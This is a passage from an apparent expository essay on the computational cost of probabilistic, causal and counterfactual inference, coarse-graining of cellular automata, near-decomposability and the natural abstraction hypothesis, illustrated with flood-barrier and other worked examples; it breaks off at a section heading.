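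Dagum and Chavez proved an upper bound on the running time of a method of this type. For each unobserved variable, they found the largest factor by which its parents could change its probability, and multiplied these factors together. The running time grows at most as the fourth power of this product. If the product is polynomial in the number of variables, so is the running time, whereas exact inference in such networks is still NP-hard. Accepting a small error therefore provably helps in these networks, assuming P ≠ NP. Observing more variables can also help, because a variable contributes a factor of 1 once we have observed all its parents.

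This condition is very strict, though. If a network has 100 variables and each variable's parents can double its probability, the product is 2^100. For the product to be no more than 10,000, the factors must average at most about 1.1, so most variables could hardly influence each other.

### When approximation is hard

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating the probability of an event in a network, given some evidence, is NP-hard for any guaranteed error below 1/2. Always answering 1/2, whatever the network, is never wrong by more than 1/2. Unless P equals NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than this on every network.

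This is because such an algorithm could solve satisfiability. We encode a formula as a network in the way described earlier, take as evidence that the last AND variable is true, and use the algorithm to estimate the probability that x_1 is true. Suppose the formula has at least one solution. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution has x_1 true. If the estimate is less than 1/2, the real probability must be below 1, so some solution has x_1 false. We then fix x_1 to that value and repeat the process for x_2. After 100 estimates we have a complete setting, which is easy to check, and it satisfies the formula if any setting does.

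In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), Kwisthout notes that the hardness proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. The hardness also applies to randomised algorithms. Huggins explains that if a fast randomised algorithm for inference existed, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which almost nobody believes is possible.

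Forward sampling is efficient for every network because it does not condition on evidence. The difficulty comes from conditioning on the formula being true, which might have a probability of 2^−100.

### When approximation is easy

Dagum and Luby's second result, from 1997, is that sampling can efficiently estimate conditional probabilities to within any fixed percentage if the number of observed variables and the network's local variance bound, B, are both small. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all combinations of the parents' values, and B is the largest ratio between the two anywhere in the network.

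Likelihood weighting shows why these conditions help. Suppose a gauge reads "extreme" with a probability between 0.02 and 0.1, depending on its parents. If we observe an extreme reading at one such gauge, no run can have more than five times the weight of another, so we need at most about five times as many runs as without evidence. With five such gauges the factor is 5^5 = 3,125, which is manageable, but with 20 it is about 10^14.

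Huggins points out that B can be small even in a network with tiny probabilities, because the ratio matters rather than their size. If an alarm goes off by accident with a probability between one and five in a million, whatever else is happening, likelihood weighting can handle it easily, while rejection sampling would discard nearly every run. But a single impossible combination, such as water passing through a shut sluice, makes B infinite.

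The condition on the number of observations is also essential, because without it approximation is NP-hard for any B above 1, according to Kwisthout's review of the 1997 paper. Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. For instance, 145 independent observations that are each 1.1 times as likely under one hypothesis as under another can together outweigh odds of a million to one against the first hypothesis.

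Huggins concludes that determinism makes efficient inference harder. This seems right for sampling, but probabilities close to 0 and 1 can help other methods. Suppose a town's flood defence has 100 parts, each of which fails independently with probability 0.001. Only 5,051 states have at most two failures, and their total probability is 99.98%. Checking whether the town floods in each of these states gives the probability of a flood to within 0.02 percentage points. This approach fails when the evidence is so unlikely that it occurs mainly in the states we left out.

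Finding the best explanation of some evidence is harder than finding a probability. After a flood, for example, the council might want to know which combination of failures most probably caused it. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (2015), Kwisthout describes this as an optimisation problem on top of an inference problem, and it stays NP-hard even in some very simple tree-like networks. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, showed that keeping all the probabilities away from 0 doesn't make the problem tractable, although it does help with estimating probabilities. Kwisthout found that the problem can be easy when one explanation is much more probable than the rest, because random sampling will then produce that explanation repeatedly.

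### The treewidth of real networks

How much these results matter in practice depends on which networks people need, and the evidence on this is patchy. ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, has been a standard test case since 1989. It has 37 variables and a treewidth of only 4, so no table needs more than about 1,000 entries and exact inference is almost instant.

Randomly generated networks can have much higher treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (Gao, 2012) studies networks with a layer of diseases and a layer of symptoms, in which each symptom has a fixed number of randomly chosen diseases as parents. With two parents per symptom, the treewidth of a large network is almost certainly very small if there are fewer than half as many symptoms as diseases. If there are more than about 1.18 times as many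 symptoms as diseases, the treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of diseases. The network still has few links at that ratio, so having few links doesn't guarantee low treewidth.

QMR-DT, a real medical network, has the same two layers, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. Gao reports that exact inference in it is generally intractable. If its treewidth were only a tenth of the number of diseases, the largest table would have about 10^18 entries.

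Yet doctors don't need a method that works for every possible choice of probability tables. QMR-DT assumes that each disease has its own independent chance of causing a symptom. David Heckerman showed in 1989 that, under this assumption, symptoms the patient doesn't have add little computation, while each symptom the patient does have doubles the work. Ten such symptoms require summing about a thousand terms, which is easy, but 40 require about a trillion. The treewidth theorems don't rule out this shortcut, because it depends on the numbers in the tables and not on the shape of the graph.

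ALARM may also be a misleading example, because people choose which networks to build. An engineer who knows that inference is slow at high treewidth can leave out weak links or merge variables until the network is manageable. The low treewidth is then a property of the model, and the real system may be much more densely connected.

When exact inference is infeasible, approximate methods often seem to do reasonably well, even in networks with high treewidth. Kwisthout cites experiments that support this, but wrote in 2015 that nobody knew whether the success had a firm theoretical basis. These methods may succeed because the evidence people meet in practice rarely resembles the evidence in Dagum and Luby's proof, which amounts to being told that a very hard puzzle has a solution. An agent trying to read an encrypted message would have evidence much more like that in the proof, since it would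 know that some key produced this exact text.

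## Computing the effect of an action

A Bayesian network can give the probability of a flood in a town that has a barrier, but a council deciding whether to build one needs the probability of a flood if it builds. Towns on dangerous rivers build more barriers, so towns with barriers may flood more often than towns without, even if every barrier helps. Similarly, Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) point out in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* that a falling barometer is evidence about the weather, but moving its needle won't bring rain.

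### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has observed variables, hidden variables and a function for each observed variable. The function calculates the variable's value from its direct causes and some of the hidden variables. For example, the height of a river might depend on the rainfall and on hidden factors such as debris in the channel. All the randomness is in the hidden variables and causes never form a loop, so once we fix the hidden variables, the functions determine every observed variable.

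An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x, which deletes the arrows into X in the network. The other functions and the probabilities of the hidden variables stay the same. For example, setting the barometer's needle by hand deletes the arrow from air pressure to the needle, so the needle's position no longer carries information about rain.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, distinguishes three levels of question: observational, interventional and counterfactual. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an invented population, 40% young and 60% old, in which 21% of the young and 79% of the old get vaccinated against a disease. Every vaccinated young person recovers. For everyone else, recovery depends only on a hidden factor that 90% of each age group has. Vaccinated old people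 recover if they have it, and unvaccinated people recover if they don't.

Among the people who got vaccinated, 91.5% recover. If everyone had to be vaccinated, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94% would recover, because the young would no longer be underrepresented. (Bläser and colleagues give 95% in their text, but their table gives 94%.) The counterfactual question is how many of the people who died unvaccinated would have recovered with the vaccine. All of them would have, because an unvaccinated person dies only if they have the hidden factor, and everyone who has it recovers when vaccinated.

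*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives the general procedure for computing a counterfactual. We use what we observed to update the probabilities of the hidden variables, then apply the intervention, and then calculate the outcome with the updated probabilities. QACI relies on a counterfactual of this kind, the reply that a person would have sent to a different file on the same day.

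### Back-door adjustment

We can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention without knowing most of the functions. Suppose the council has records from 1,000 towns over the same 20 years.

| River | Barrier | Towns | Towns that flooded | Share flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Yes | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Quiet | No | 540 | 54 | 10% |
| Dangerous | Yes | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Dangerous | No | 100 | 60 | 60% |

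Barriers halve the risk of flooding on each kind of river, but towns with barriers flooded more often overall. Of the 360 towns with a barrier, 93 flooded (25.8%), compared with 114 of the 640 without one (17.8%). The rate is 8 percentage points higher for towns with barriers because 83% of them are on dangerous rivers, compared with 16% of the towns without.

Back-door adjustment corrects this by giving both groups the same mix of rivers. If Z is the kind of river, X the barrier and Y the flood, then

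P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Since 60% of all the towns are on quiet rivers, the chance of a flood would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 15% if every town had a barrier, and 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 30% if none did. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) has the same form, but it weights each kind of river by P(Z = z | X = x), its share among towns that made choice x.

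A council knows which kind of river it is on, so it should use the reduction for that kind of river instead of the 15-point average. A reduction of 8 points would justify the barrier's cost. The reduction is 30 points on a dangerous river but only 5 on a quiet one, so the barrier isn't worth building on a quiet river, even though the average is well above 8.

This calculation needs no hydraulics, no weather model and no account of how councils make decisions. It does rely on assumptions that can't be checked from the table. The most important is that, among towns on the same kind of river, nothing else affects both the decision to build and the risk of a flood. If richer towns build more barriers and also keep their drains clear, the estimated effect of the barriers will include the effect of the clear drains. Such an omission can even reverse the estimate, as when leaving out the kind of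 river turned a reduction of 15 points into an increase of 8.

The council also has to assume that building barriers doesn't affect Z, and that one town's barrier doesn't push water into the next town. Each kind of river must have some towns with barriers and some without. The counts must also be large enough, but the 5% in the table comes from only three floods.

Adjusting for more factors makes the first assumption more plausible, but it divides the towns into more groups. With 30 yes-or-no factors there are about a billion groups, so nearly every town would be alone in its group, with nothing to compare it to. Statisticians then usually fit a formula that shares information between similar groups, which adds an assumption about the formula's shape. A randomised experiment avoids the problem by assigning the treatment by coin toss, which removes the real influences that the arrows into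 X represent, but few countries would allocate flood barriers this way.

### Identification

Without causal assumptions, no amount of observation would be enough to compute the effect of an action. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander et al., 2024) compares two models in which two hidden coin flips determine variables A and B, each 0 or 1. In the first model, A is 1 if the first coin lands heads, and B is 1 if the second does. In the second model, A is 1 if the coins match, and B is 1 if the first coin lands heads or if A is 1 and the second coin lands heads. Both models produce all four combinations of A and B equally often. But if we set A to 1, the probability that B is 1 is 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second.

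Observations do limit the answer to a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. In half of all cases A is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and B is 1 in half of those. In the remaining cases, B might become 1 in all of them, none of them, or any fraction in between. Similar limits can be calculated for the difference between acting and not acting, but they always include zero, so they cannot show on their own that a barrier works.

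A causal query is identifiable if every model with the assumed arrows and the observed frequencies gives the same answer. Some queries are identifiable even when a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, use the standard example of smoking. Suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and an unrecorded gene may affect smoking and cancer but has no direct effect on tar. We can't adjust for the gene. However, the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers is entirely due to smoking, and we can find the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking. Combining the two gives

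P(cancer | do(smoking = x)) = Σ_z P(tar = z | smoking = x) Σ_x′ P(cancer | smoking = x′, tar = z) P(smoking = x′)

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do as expressions without it. In 2006 Ilya Shpitser and Pearl published a complete algorithm for this. Given the arrows and the places where hidden common causes may exist, it either finds a formula in terms of observed frequencies or shows that none exists.

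The algorithm takes polynomial time only if it can write sums with a summation sign, as *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) notes. Writing out every term would take exponential time, so finding a formula can be much quicker than evaluating it. The algorithm also takes the arrows as given, so the council would still have to defend them.

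### Twin networks and the cost of a counterfactual

If we have a complete model, including every function and the probabilities of the hidden variables, predicting the result of an intervention takes no more computation than ordinary inference, because the intervention only deletes arrows from the network. Both take time proportional to the size of the network and exponential in its treewidth w, which measures how far the network is from a tree.

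Computing a counterfactual seems to require more computation. Hidden variables that start out independent can become dependent once we observe their effects. Storing the updated probabilities of 100 yes-or-no hidden variables could then take a table with 2^100 entries.

Alexander Balke and Pearl showed in 1994 how to avoid storing this table. Their twin network has one set of hidden variables but two copies of every variable that has causes, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. We enter the observations in the actual copy, make the intervention in the imagined copy, and use variable elimination to find the probability we want. Because the two copies share the hidden variables, observations in the actual copy can change the probabilities in the imagined one.

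Han and colleagues proved that if a network has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. They start with the best order for eliminating variables from the original network, in which no step involves more than w + 1 variables. In the twin network, they follow the same order but eliminate each variable's copy immediately after the variable itself. Each step then involves only the variables from the matching step in the original network and their copies, which is at most 2(w + 1) variables. The width is one less than the largest number of variables in any step, so it is at most 2w + 1.

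If the treewidth w is 10 and every variable is yes-or-no, the largest table has 2^11 = 2,048 entries for an ordinary query and at most 2^22, or about 4.2 million, for a counterfactual. In general, the computation needed for a counterfactual is at most about the square of that for an ordinary query. If ordinary inference is feasible because the treewidth is low, counterfactuals are usually feasible too.

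Questions that involve more than two situations require more computation. An engineer might test a circuit with two inputs and ask what it would do with a third. With N copies, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1, so three copies at w = 10 could need a table with 8.6 billion entries.

In practice, the computation needed is often below these limits. Han and colleagues tested random networks of 50 to 300 variables, using rules of thumb to find elimination orders, and the twin network's width was always less than double the original's and often much less. In *Causal Modelling of Support Interventions for Student Competency Assessment* (2026), duplicating variables adds no complexity, because each duplicated variable is either observed or queried. For models written as logic programs, *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) offers another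 way to reduce a counterfactual to ordinary inference, without a twin network.

The main difficulty is getting a complete model. Even a perfect randomised experiment usually doesn't determine a counterfactual. Suppose an experiment shows that 60% of towns on dangerous rivers flood without a barrier and 30% flood with one. If barriers never cause floods, the probability that a barrier would have saved a town that flooded without one is (60 − 30)/60, or 50%. But if barriers save every town that would otherwise flood, and divert water into three-quarters of the towns that would otherwise stay dry, the experiment would give the same figures and the probability would be 100%. The engineers could rule out this second possibility only by knowing something about how barriers work.

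The council can decide whether to build without settling this, because the expected damage depends on the 60% and the 30%, which the experiment provides.

### Deciding whether any model fits

An investigator without a complete model may have a list of statements, such as "20% of towns flood" and "if every town had a barrier, at most 10% would flood". The satisfiability problem for causal models is to decide whether any structural causal model makes all the statements true. Solving it also shows whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, because the conclusion follows exactly when no model makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false.

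The difficulty depends on the level of the statements and on the arithmetic they may use. Dörfler and colleagues classify the problems as follows. Each problem is complete for the class shown, meaning it is among the hardest in that class.

| Arithmetic allowed | Observing | Intervening | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probabilities, or sums of them | NP | NP | NP |
| Products as well | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
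| Single probabilities or sums, with summation signs | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Products as well, with summation signs | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that we can turn into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE. NP^PP is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may involve solving counting problems. NEXP is also like NP, but solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The class succ-∃ℝ is the version of ∃ℝ for exponentially large systems that have a short description, and it contains NEXP.

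Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo proved the NP result for observing in 1990. Mossé and colleagues extended it to the other two levels and proved the results in the ∃ℝ row. They concluded that causal reasoning is no harder than reasoning about probabilities, in the sense that both belong to the same class. The NP results hold because, if any model satisfies the statements, so does one in which only polynomially many combinations of hidden values have a probability above zero. A computer can check a model that small quickly.

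Summation signs change this because they let a short statement refer to exponentially many probabilities. Van der Zander and colleagues proved that the problem with products and summation signs is complete for succ-∃ℝ at the first two levels, and Dörfler and colleagues extended the result to counterfactuals. Dörfler and colleagues also proved the results in the third row, the only one in which the levels differ. At the observing level, a summation sign can count the solutions of a logical formula. At the intervening level, a sum over all possible interventions can require the model to respond correctly to every one of them, like a strategy that must work against every move by an opponent. A computer can check these interventions one at a time and reuse its memory, but counterfactual statements compare different interventions on the same hidden values, so for those the computer may have to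 keep track of the whole exponentially large model.

In 2025, Bläser and colleagues showed that specifying the network of arrows in advance raises the PSPACE entry in the third row to NEXP. Specifying the arrows adds conditions that the model has to meet. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) identified the first provably easy cases. For observational statements that combine probabilities only by addition, without summation signs, the problem is tractable if each variable has few possible values and the graph linking variables that appear in the same probability has low treewidth. Low treewidth is not enough for interventions, but the paper gives an efficient method for interventions and counterfactuals when the statements involve few variables with few values each.

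These results are consistent with the modest amount of computation twin networks require, because Han and colleagues start with a complete model, while the satisfiability problem requires finding one or showing that none exists. Ganian and colleagues note that, given a model with n observed variables and the values of its hidden variables, we can check any counterfactual statement in about n² steps, plus the length of the statement. If we know only the probabilities of the hidden variables, we have to add up many such cases. Mossé and colleagues cite a proof by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz that finding the probability of a causal statement in a given model is #P-complete. Exact inference in a Bayesian network has the same worst-case difficulty.

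An agent that trusts one model can answer counterfactuals with about as much computation as its other predictions need. It can be far harder to guarantee an answer that holds for every model consistent with what the agent knows.

### Which event was the cause

After a flood, an insurer might want to know whether a particular broken sluice caused it. This is a question of actual causation, and it can be hard to answer even if we know the model and all the hidden values. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw was clearly the cause, but the bottle would have broken without it, because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle instead.

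Halpern and Pearl's definition deals with this by also considering changes to other variables. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw can count as a cause. The outcome depends on Billy's throw in the same way if Suzy doesn't throw. But the definition also requires the bottle to still break when we set any of the variables between the throw and the outcome back to their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed, his throw doesn't break the bottle, so his throw isn't a cause.

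Each of these checks is a quick calculation, but there may be exponentially many combinations of variables to consider. Deciding whether an event was a cause under the original 2001 definition is NP-complete if all the variables are yes-or-no. If variables can take more values, it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved that the 2005 version is harder. It is complete for a class called D₂ᴾ, because a cause may combine several events and we must also check that no smaller combination would do. If we consider only single events as causes, the problem is again complete for Σ₂ᴾ.

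Halpern simplified the definition of actual causality again in 2015. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) reports that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under this version, and does the check with a SAT solver, the kind of program engineers use to verify chip designs. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) develops approximate algorithms for finding the causes.

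The answer can also depend on which variables the model includes. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, and not whose rock hit it, Billy's throw also counts as a cause.

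## Leaving out detail

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with fewer variables that summarise it. For example, a model of a river with 100 yes-or-no variables leaves out nearly everything about the river, including the position of every water molecule. Prediction can then take far less computation, provided that the omitted details don't affect how the summary variables change.

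### A litre of gas

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Describing them takes three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10^23 numbers in all. Nobody could measure these, and the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out. Yet if we seal the air in a rigid container and heat it from 300 to 330 degrees above absolute zero, we can predict that its pressure will rise by 10%. We calculate this from the gas law, using only the temperature, volume and number of molecules.

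The law works because the pressure on a wall comes from an enormous number of molecular impacts. Relative to the total, random variations in a sum of N independent contributions shrink as 1/√N, which is about 10^−11 here. Collisions also spread energy through the gas, so almost any arrangement of the molecules with the same total energy soon produces the same pressure.

We can state the general condition exactly. Let x be the detailed state, f the rule that advances it by one step, P the function that summarises it, and g a rule that advances the summary. The coarse description works if, for every x,

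P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

Evolving the full state and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising the state and then evolving the summary. If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, so someone who cares only about the summary can discard the details at the start.

Suppose two reservoirs can each hold 10 million cubic metres of water, and a summary records only their total, which is 12 million today. Tomorrow each reservoir will receive another 2 million. If each holds 6 million today, the total will rise to 16 million. If one holds 10 million and the other 2 million, the full one will overflow and the total will reach only 14 million. No rule can predict tomorrow's total from today's total alone, because the same total can lead to different results.

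### Coarse versions of cellular automata

The gas law is only approximate, but cellular automata allow an exact test because a computer can try every possible summary of a small block of cells. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse versions of all 256 elementary automata, including some that Wolfram thought irreducible. Their 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives more results.

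They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a function P to turn each block into one coarse cell. They then looked for a second automaton whose single step on the coarse cells gives the same result as running the original for N steps and then applying P. To test each P, they ran the original for N steps on every possible stretch of three blocks. P succeeds if the new coarse value of the middle block depends only on the three old coarse values. They excluded any P that gives every block the same value, since it would always succeed.

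They searched in two ways. First, they required the coarse cells to hold 0 or 1, like the original cells, and tried every P for blocks of up to four cells. Four cells have 16 possible patterns, so there are 2^16 − 2 = 65,534 functions to try. Second, they tried to discard as little detail as possible by merging two patterns into one coarse value, then merging only the further patterns needed to keep the coarse rule consistent. Repeating this for every starting pair will find a coarse version with that block size if one exists.

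Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 automata. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules made from them by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they failed on these rules because of limited computing power.

Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the coarse version is Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Under Rule 128, stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends until they disappear, so we can predict them from their lengths. The match is exact because Rule 146 can only produce three 1s in a row from five 1s in a row. Three steps earlier, there must have been nine 1s in a row, which fill three whole blocks.

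Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. If we replace each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, we get an automaton with three possible values per cell that still tracks the traffic jams.

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found that it has a coarse version that is trivial to predict. They used blocks of five cells and counted a block as 1 only if it reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so every coarse cell is 0 from the first step onward. The rule produces 010 only from the five cells 11100, so 01010 would need two copies of 11100, one starting two cells after the other, which would require one cell to be both 0 and 1.

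### What the coarse versions lose

This coarse version of Rule 110 loses the result of every computation that Rule 110 could carry out. It can predict only that 01010 will not appear again. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial. They also found coarse versions of Rule 110 that keep much more. With blocks of 12 cells, for example, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns by merging those that have the same effect on later rows. These versions preserve the long-run behaviour, but they are about as complex as Rule 110.

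The coarse version of Rule 146 discards details that matter. Changing a few cells in the starting row can alter the later rows over an ever wider area without changing the coarse version. The coarse version also soon has little left to predict, because almost every coarse cell becomes 0 while Rule 146 continues to produce complicated patterns. Nine steps after a random start, a coarse cell is 1 only if 21 particular cells in the starting row were all 1, which has a probability of about one in two million.

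The 2004 paper also describes an automaton whose cells each hold a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a process that is easy to predict, but this does not help predict the letters.

A less artificial case is Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 states per cell. One of its coarse versions predicts where three kinds of lasting structure will be and omits everything more complicated. But Albert and Culik left part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld had to fill in the gaps in a particular way to get this result.

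They conclude that computational irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually want only coarse information. Their experiments show that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but these may not include the feature an agent needs to know about.

They also conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. The rule for large blocks follows from a short rule for single cells, so its huge table is full of regularities. In random samples of 10,000 automata, the share with at least one pattern that never reappears approached 100% as the blocks grew. Such a pattern guarantees only a trivial coarse version like Rule 110's. In a second experiment, which required P to give half the patterns the value 0 and half the value 1, regular rules were also easier to coarse-grain. This is better evidence for useful coarse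 versions, but not a proof.

### Interventions on coarse variables

An agent choosing between actions needs a coarse description that stays accurate when the agent intervenes. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) give a condition for this in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Each allowed intervention on the detailed variables must correspond to an intervention on the coarse ones. Making the detailed intervention and then summarising the outcome must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. For example, working out how heating a gas changes the motion of every molecule and then calculating the pressure should give the same result as raising the temperature in the gas law.

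They use cholesterol to illustrate how this can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the medical consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Suppose the risk in per cent is 5 + 4 × LDL − 5 × HDL, where the numbers are invented.

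| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual diet | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Diet A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16% |
| Diet B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7% |

Both diets raise the total from 4 to 5, but diet A makes heart disease more likely and diet B makes it less likely. P(heart disease | do(total = 5)) therefore has no single value, and larger trials of either diet would not provide one. We could fix the model by keeping LDL and HDL separate. The total alone would also be enough if every available diet raised both kinds equally, because a total of 5 would then always mean 3.5 of LDL and 1.5 of HDL, and a risk of 11.5%. Whether a summary is good enough depends on which actions are possible.

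Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a causal model can sometimes use averages in place of individual quantities. Suppose several reservoirs release water that raises the levels at several towns, and the effects add up. If a cubic metre from any reservoir raises the towns' levels by the same total amount, the average release determines how much the average level rises, even if each reservoir affects different towns, but it doesn't determine which town floods.

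Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose one model has two lamps and the second always copies the first, while another model has two independent lamps. If we can only set the first lamp in the copying model, and can only set both lamps to the same value in the other, the two models agree on these interventions. Each then counts as a coarse version of the other, although neither is a simpler description of the other. The definition allows this because it lets us choose which interventions correspond separately from how we summarise the states.

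Beckers and Halpern propose a stricter definition, in which the summary of the states determines which interventions correspond. The summary must also work for any probabilities of the hidden variables. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) similarly uses a single map for states and interventions, but its theory starts from probabilities instead of functions.

Some interventions on detailed variables have no counterpart in a coarse model, even a useful one. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples describes a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. Setting only the mass doesn't correspond to setting the energies to particular values, because they also depend on the speed and height. The coarse model is valid if we only allow interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

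In another example, a campaign can run two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who belong to three groups of 33. If the members of each group respond in the same way, a model that records only each group's total vote correctly predicts the effect of the advertisements. The model can't represent a change to one particular person's vote, but the campaign doesn't need it to.

All these definitions require an exact match, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work. An approximate match is often enough to choose between actions whose results differ widely.

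### Near-decomposability

Approximate summaries work well for a common kind of system that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In such a system, the components within each part interact strongly, but the parts interact only weakly with each other.

His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every 10 minutes, while the difference between two rooms' average temperatures halves every 10 hours. If both differences start at 8 degrees, after two hours the cubicles differ by only 0.002 degrees and the rooms still differ by about 7. From then on, one temperature for each room is enough to predict the slow changes in the whole building. During the first few minutes,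 we can study each room separately, because hardly any heat has passed through the walls.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando proved in 1961 that in systems of linear equations with weak enough links between the parts, each part behaves almost independently over short periods and responds almost only to summaries of the others over long periods.

Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable because evolution can more easily build them from stable parts. He also suggested that we may have trouble noticing or understanding complex systems that are not nearly decomposable, so the ones we know about could make the world look easier to summarise than it is. Weak links between parts can also become stronger, either through an action, such as opening a door between two rooms, or through an event, such as a flood joining fields that the river's banks normally keep apart.

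### Natural abstractions

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits into a summary much smaller than the system, and many kinds of mind, human or artificial, will learn to use roughly the same summaries. If so, an AI might have concepts that match human ones, such as "tree" or "person", which would make it easier to specify what people want.

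Wentworth and David Lorell develop a mathematical version in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose we observe two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2. A latent variable L is natural if we can work out L from either part alone and, once we know L, X_1 gives no further information about X_2. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it in either half of the container, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one half gives almost no further information about the other half.

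These conditions guarantee that one agent can translate its concepts into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 but use different latent variables. Alice's variable A is natural, so we can calculate it from X_1 alone or from X_2 alone, and the two results must always agree. Bob's variable B only has to make X_1 and X_2 independent once we know B. The two results are then also independent given B, so they can always agree only if neither varies once B is known. B therefore determines A, and every distinction in Alice's concept is also in Bob's.

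*Natural Latents* shows that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. The theorems also cover latent variables that meet the conditions only approximately. The paper points out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

The theorems don't show that natural latent variables exist for most of the things we care about. Suppose two river gauges each read high half the time and agree on three days out of four. Every combination of readings sometimes occurs, so the only quantity we can work out with certainty from either gauge alone is a constant. A constant can't explain why the gauges usually agree, so they have no exact natural latent variable.

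The theorems also don't show that minds will use natural latent variables when they exist. *Natural Latents* offers only an intuitive argument for this. A natural latent variable is the smallest one that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a little information has a reason to use it. It also contains everything we can learn from either part alone, which makes it useful to a system with missing data.

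Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the research in 2023, in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They objected that the theorems available then did not support the main claims about minds or cover approximations, and that there was little experimental evidence. The 2025 paper resolves the objection about approximations, but leaves the claims about minds largely untested.

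Comparisons of neural networks provide some indirect evidence. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as vision models and language models become more capable, their representations of which things are similar match more closely. But the match was still only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The networks also learned from pictures and text that people had chosen to produce, so the match might come partly from shared human concepts.

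### Computational closure

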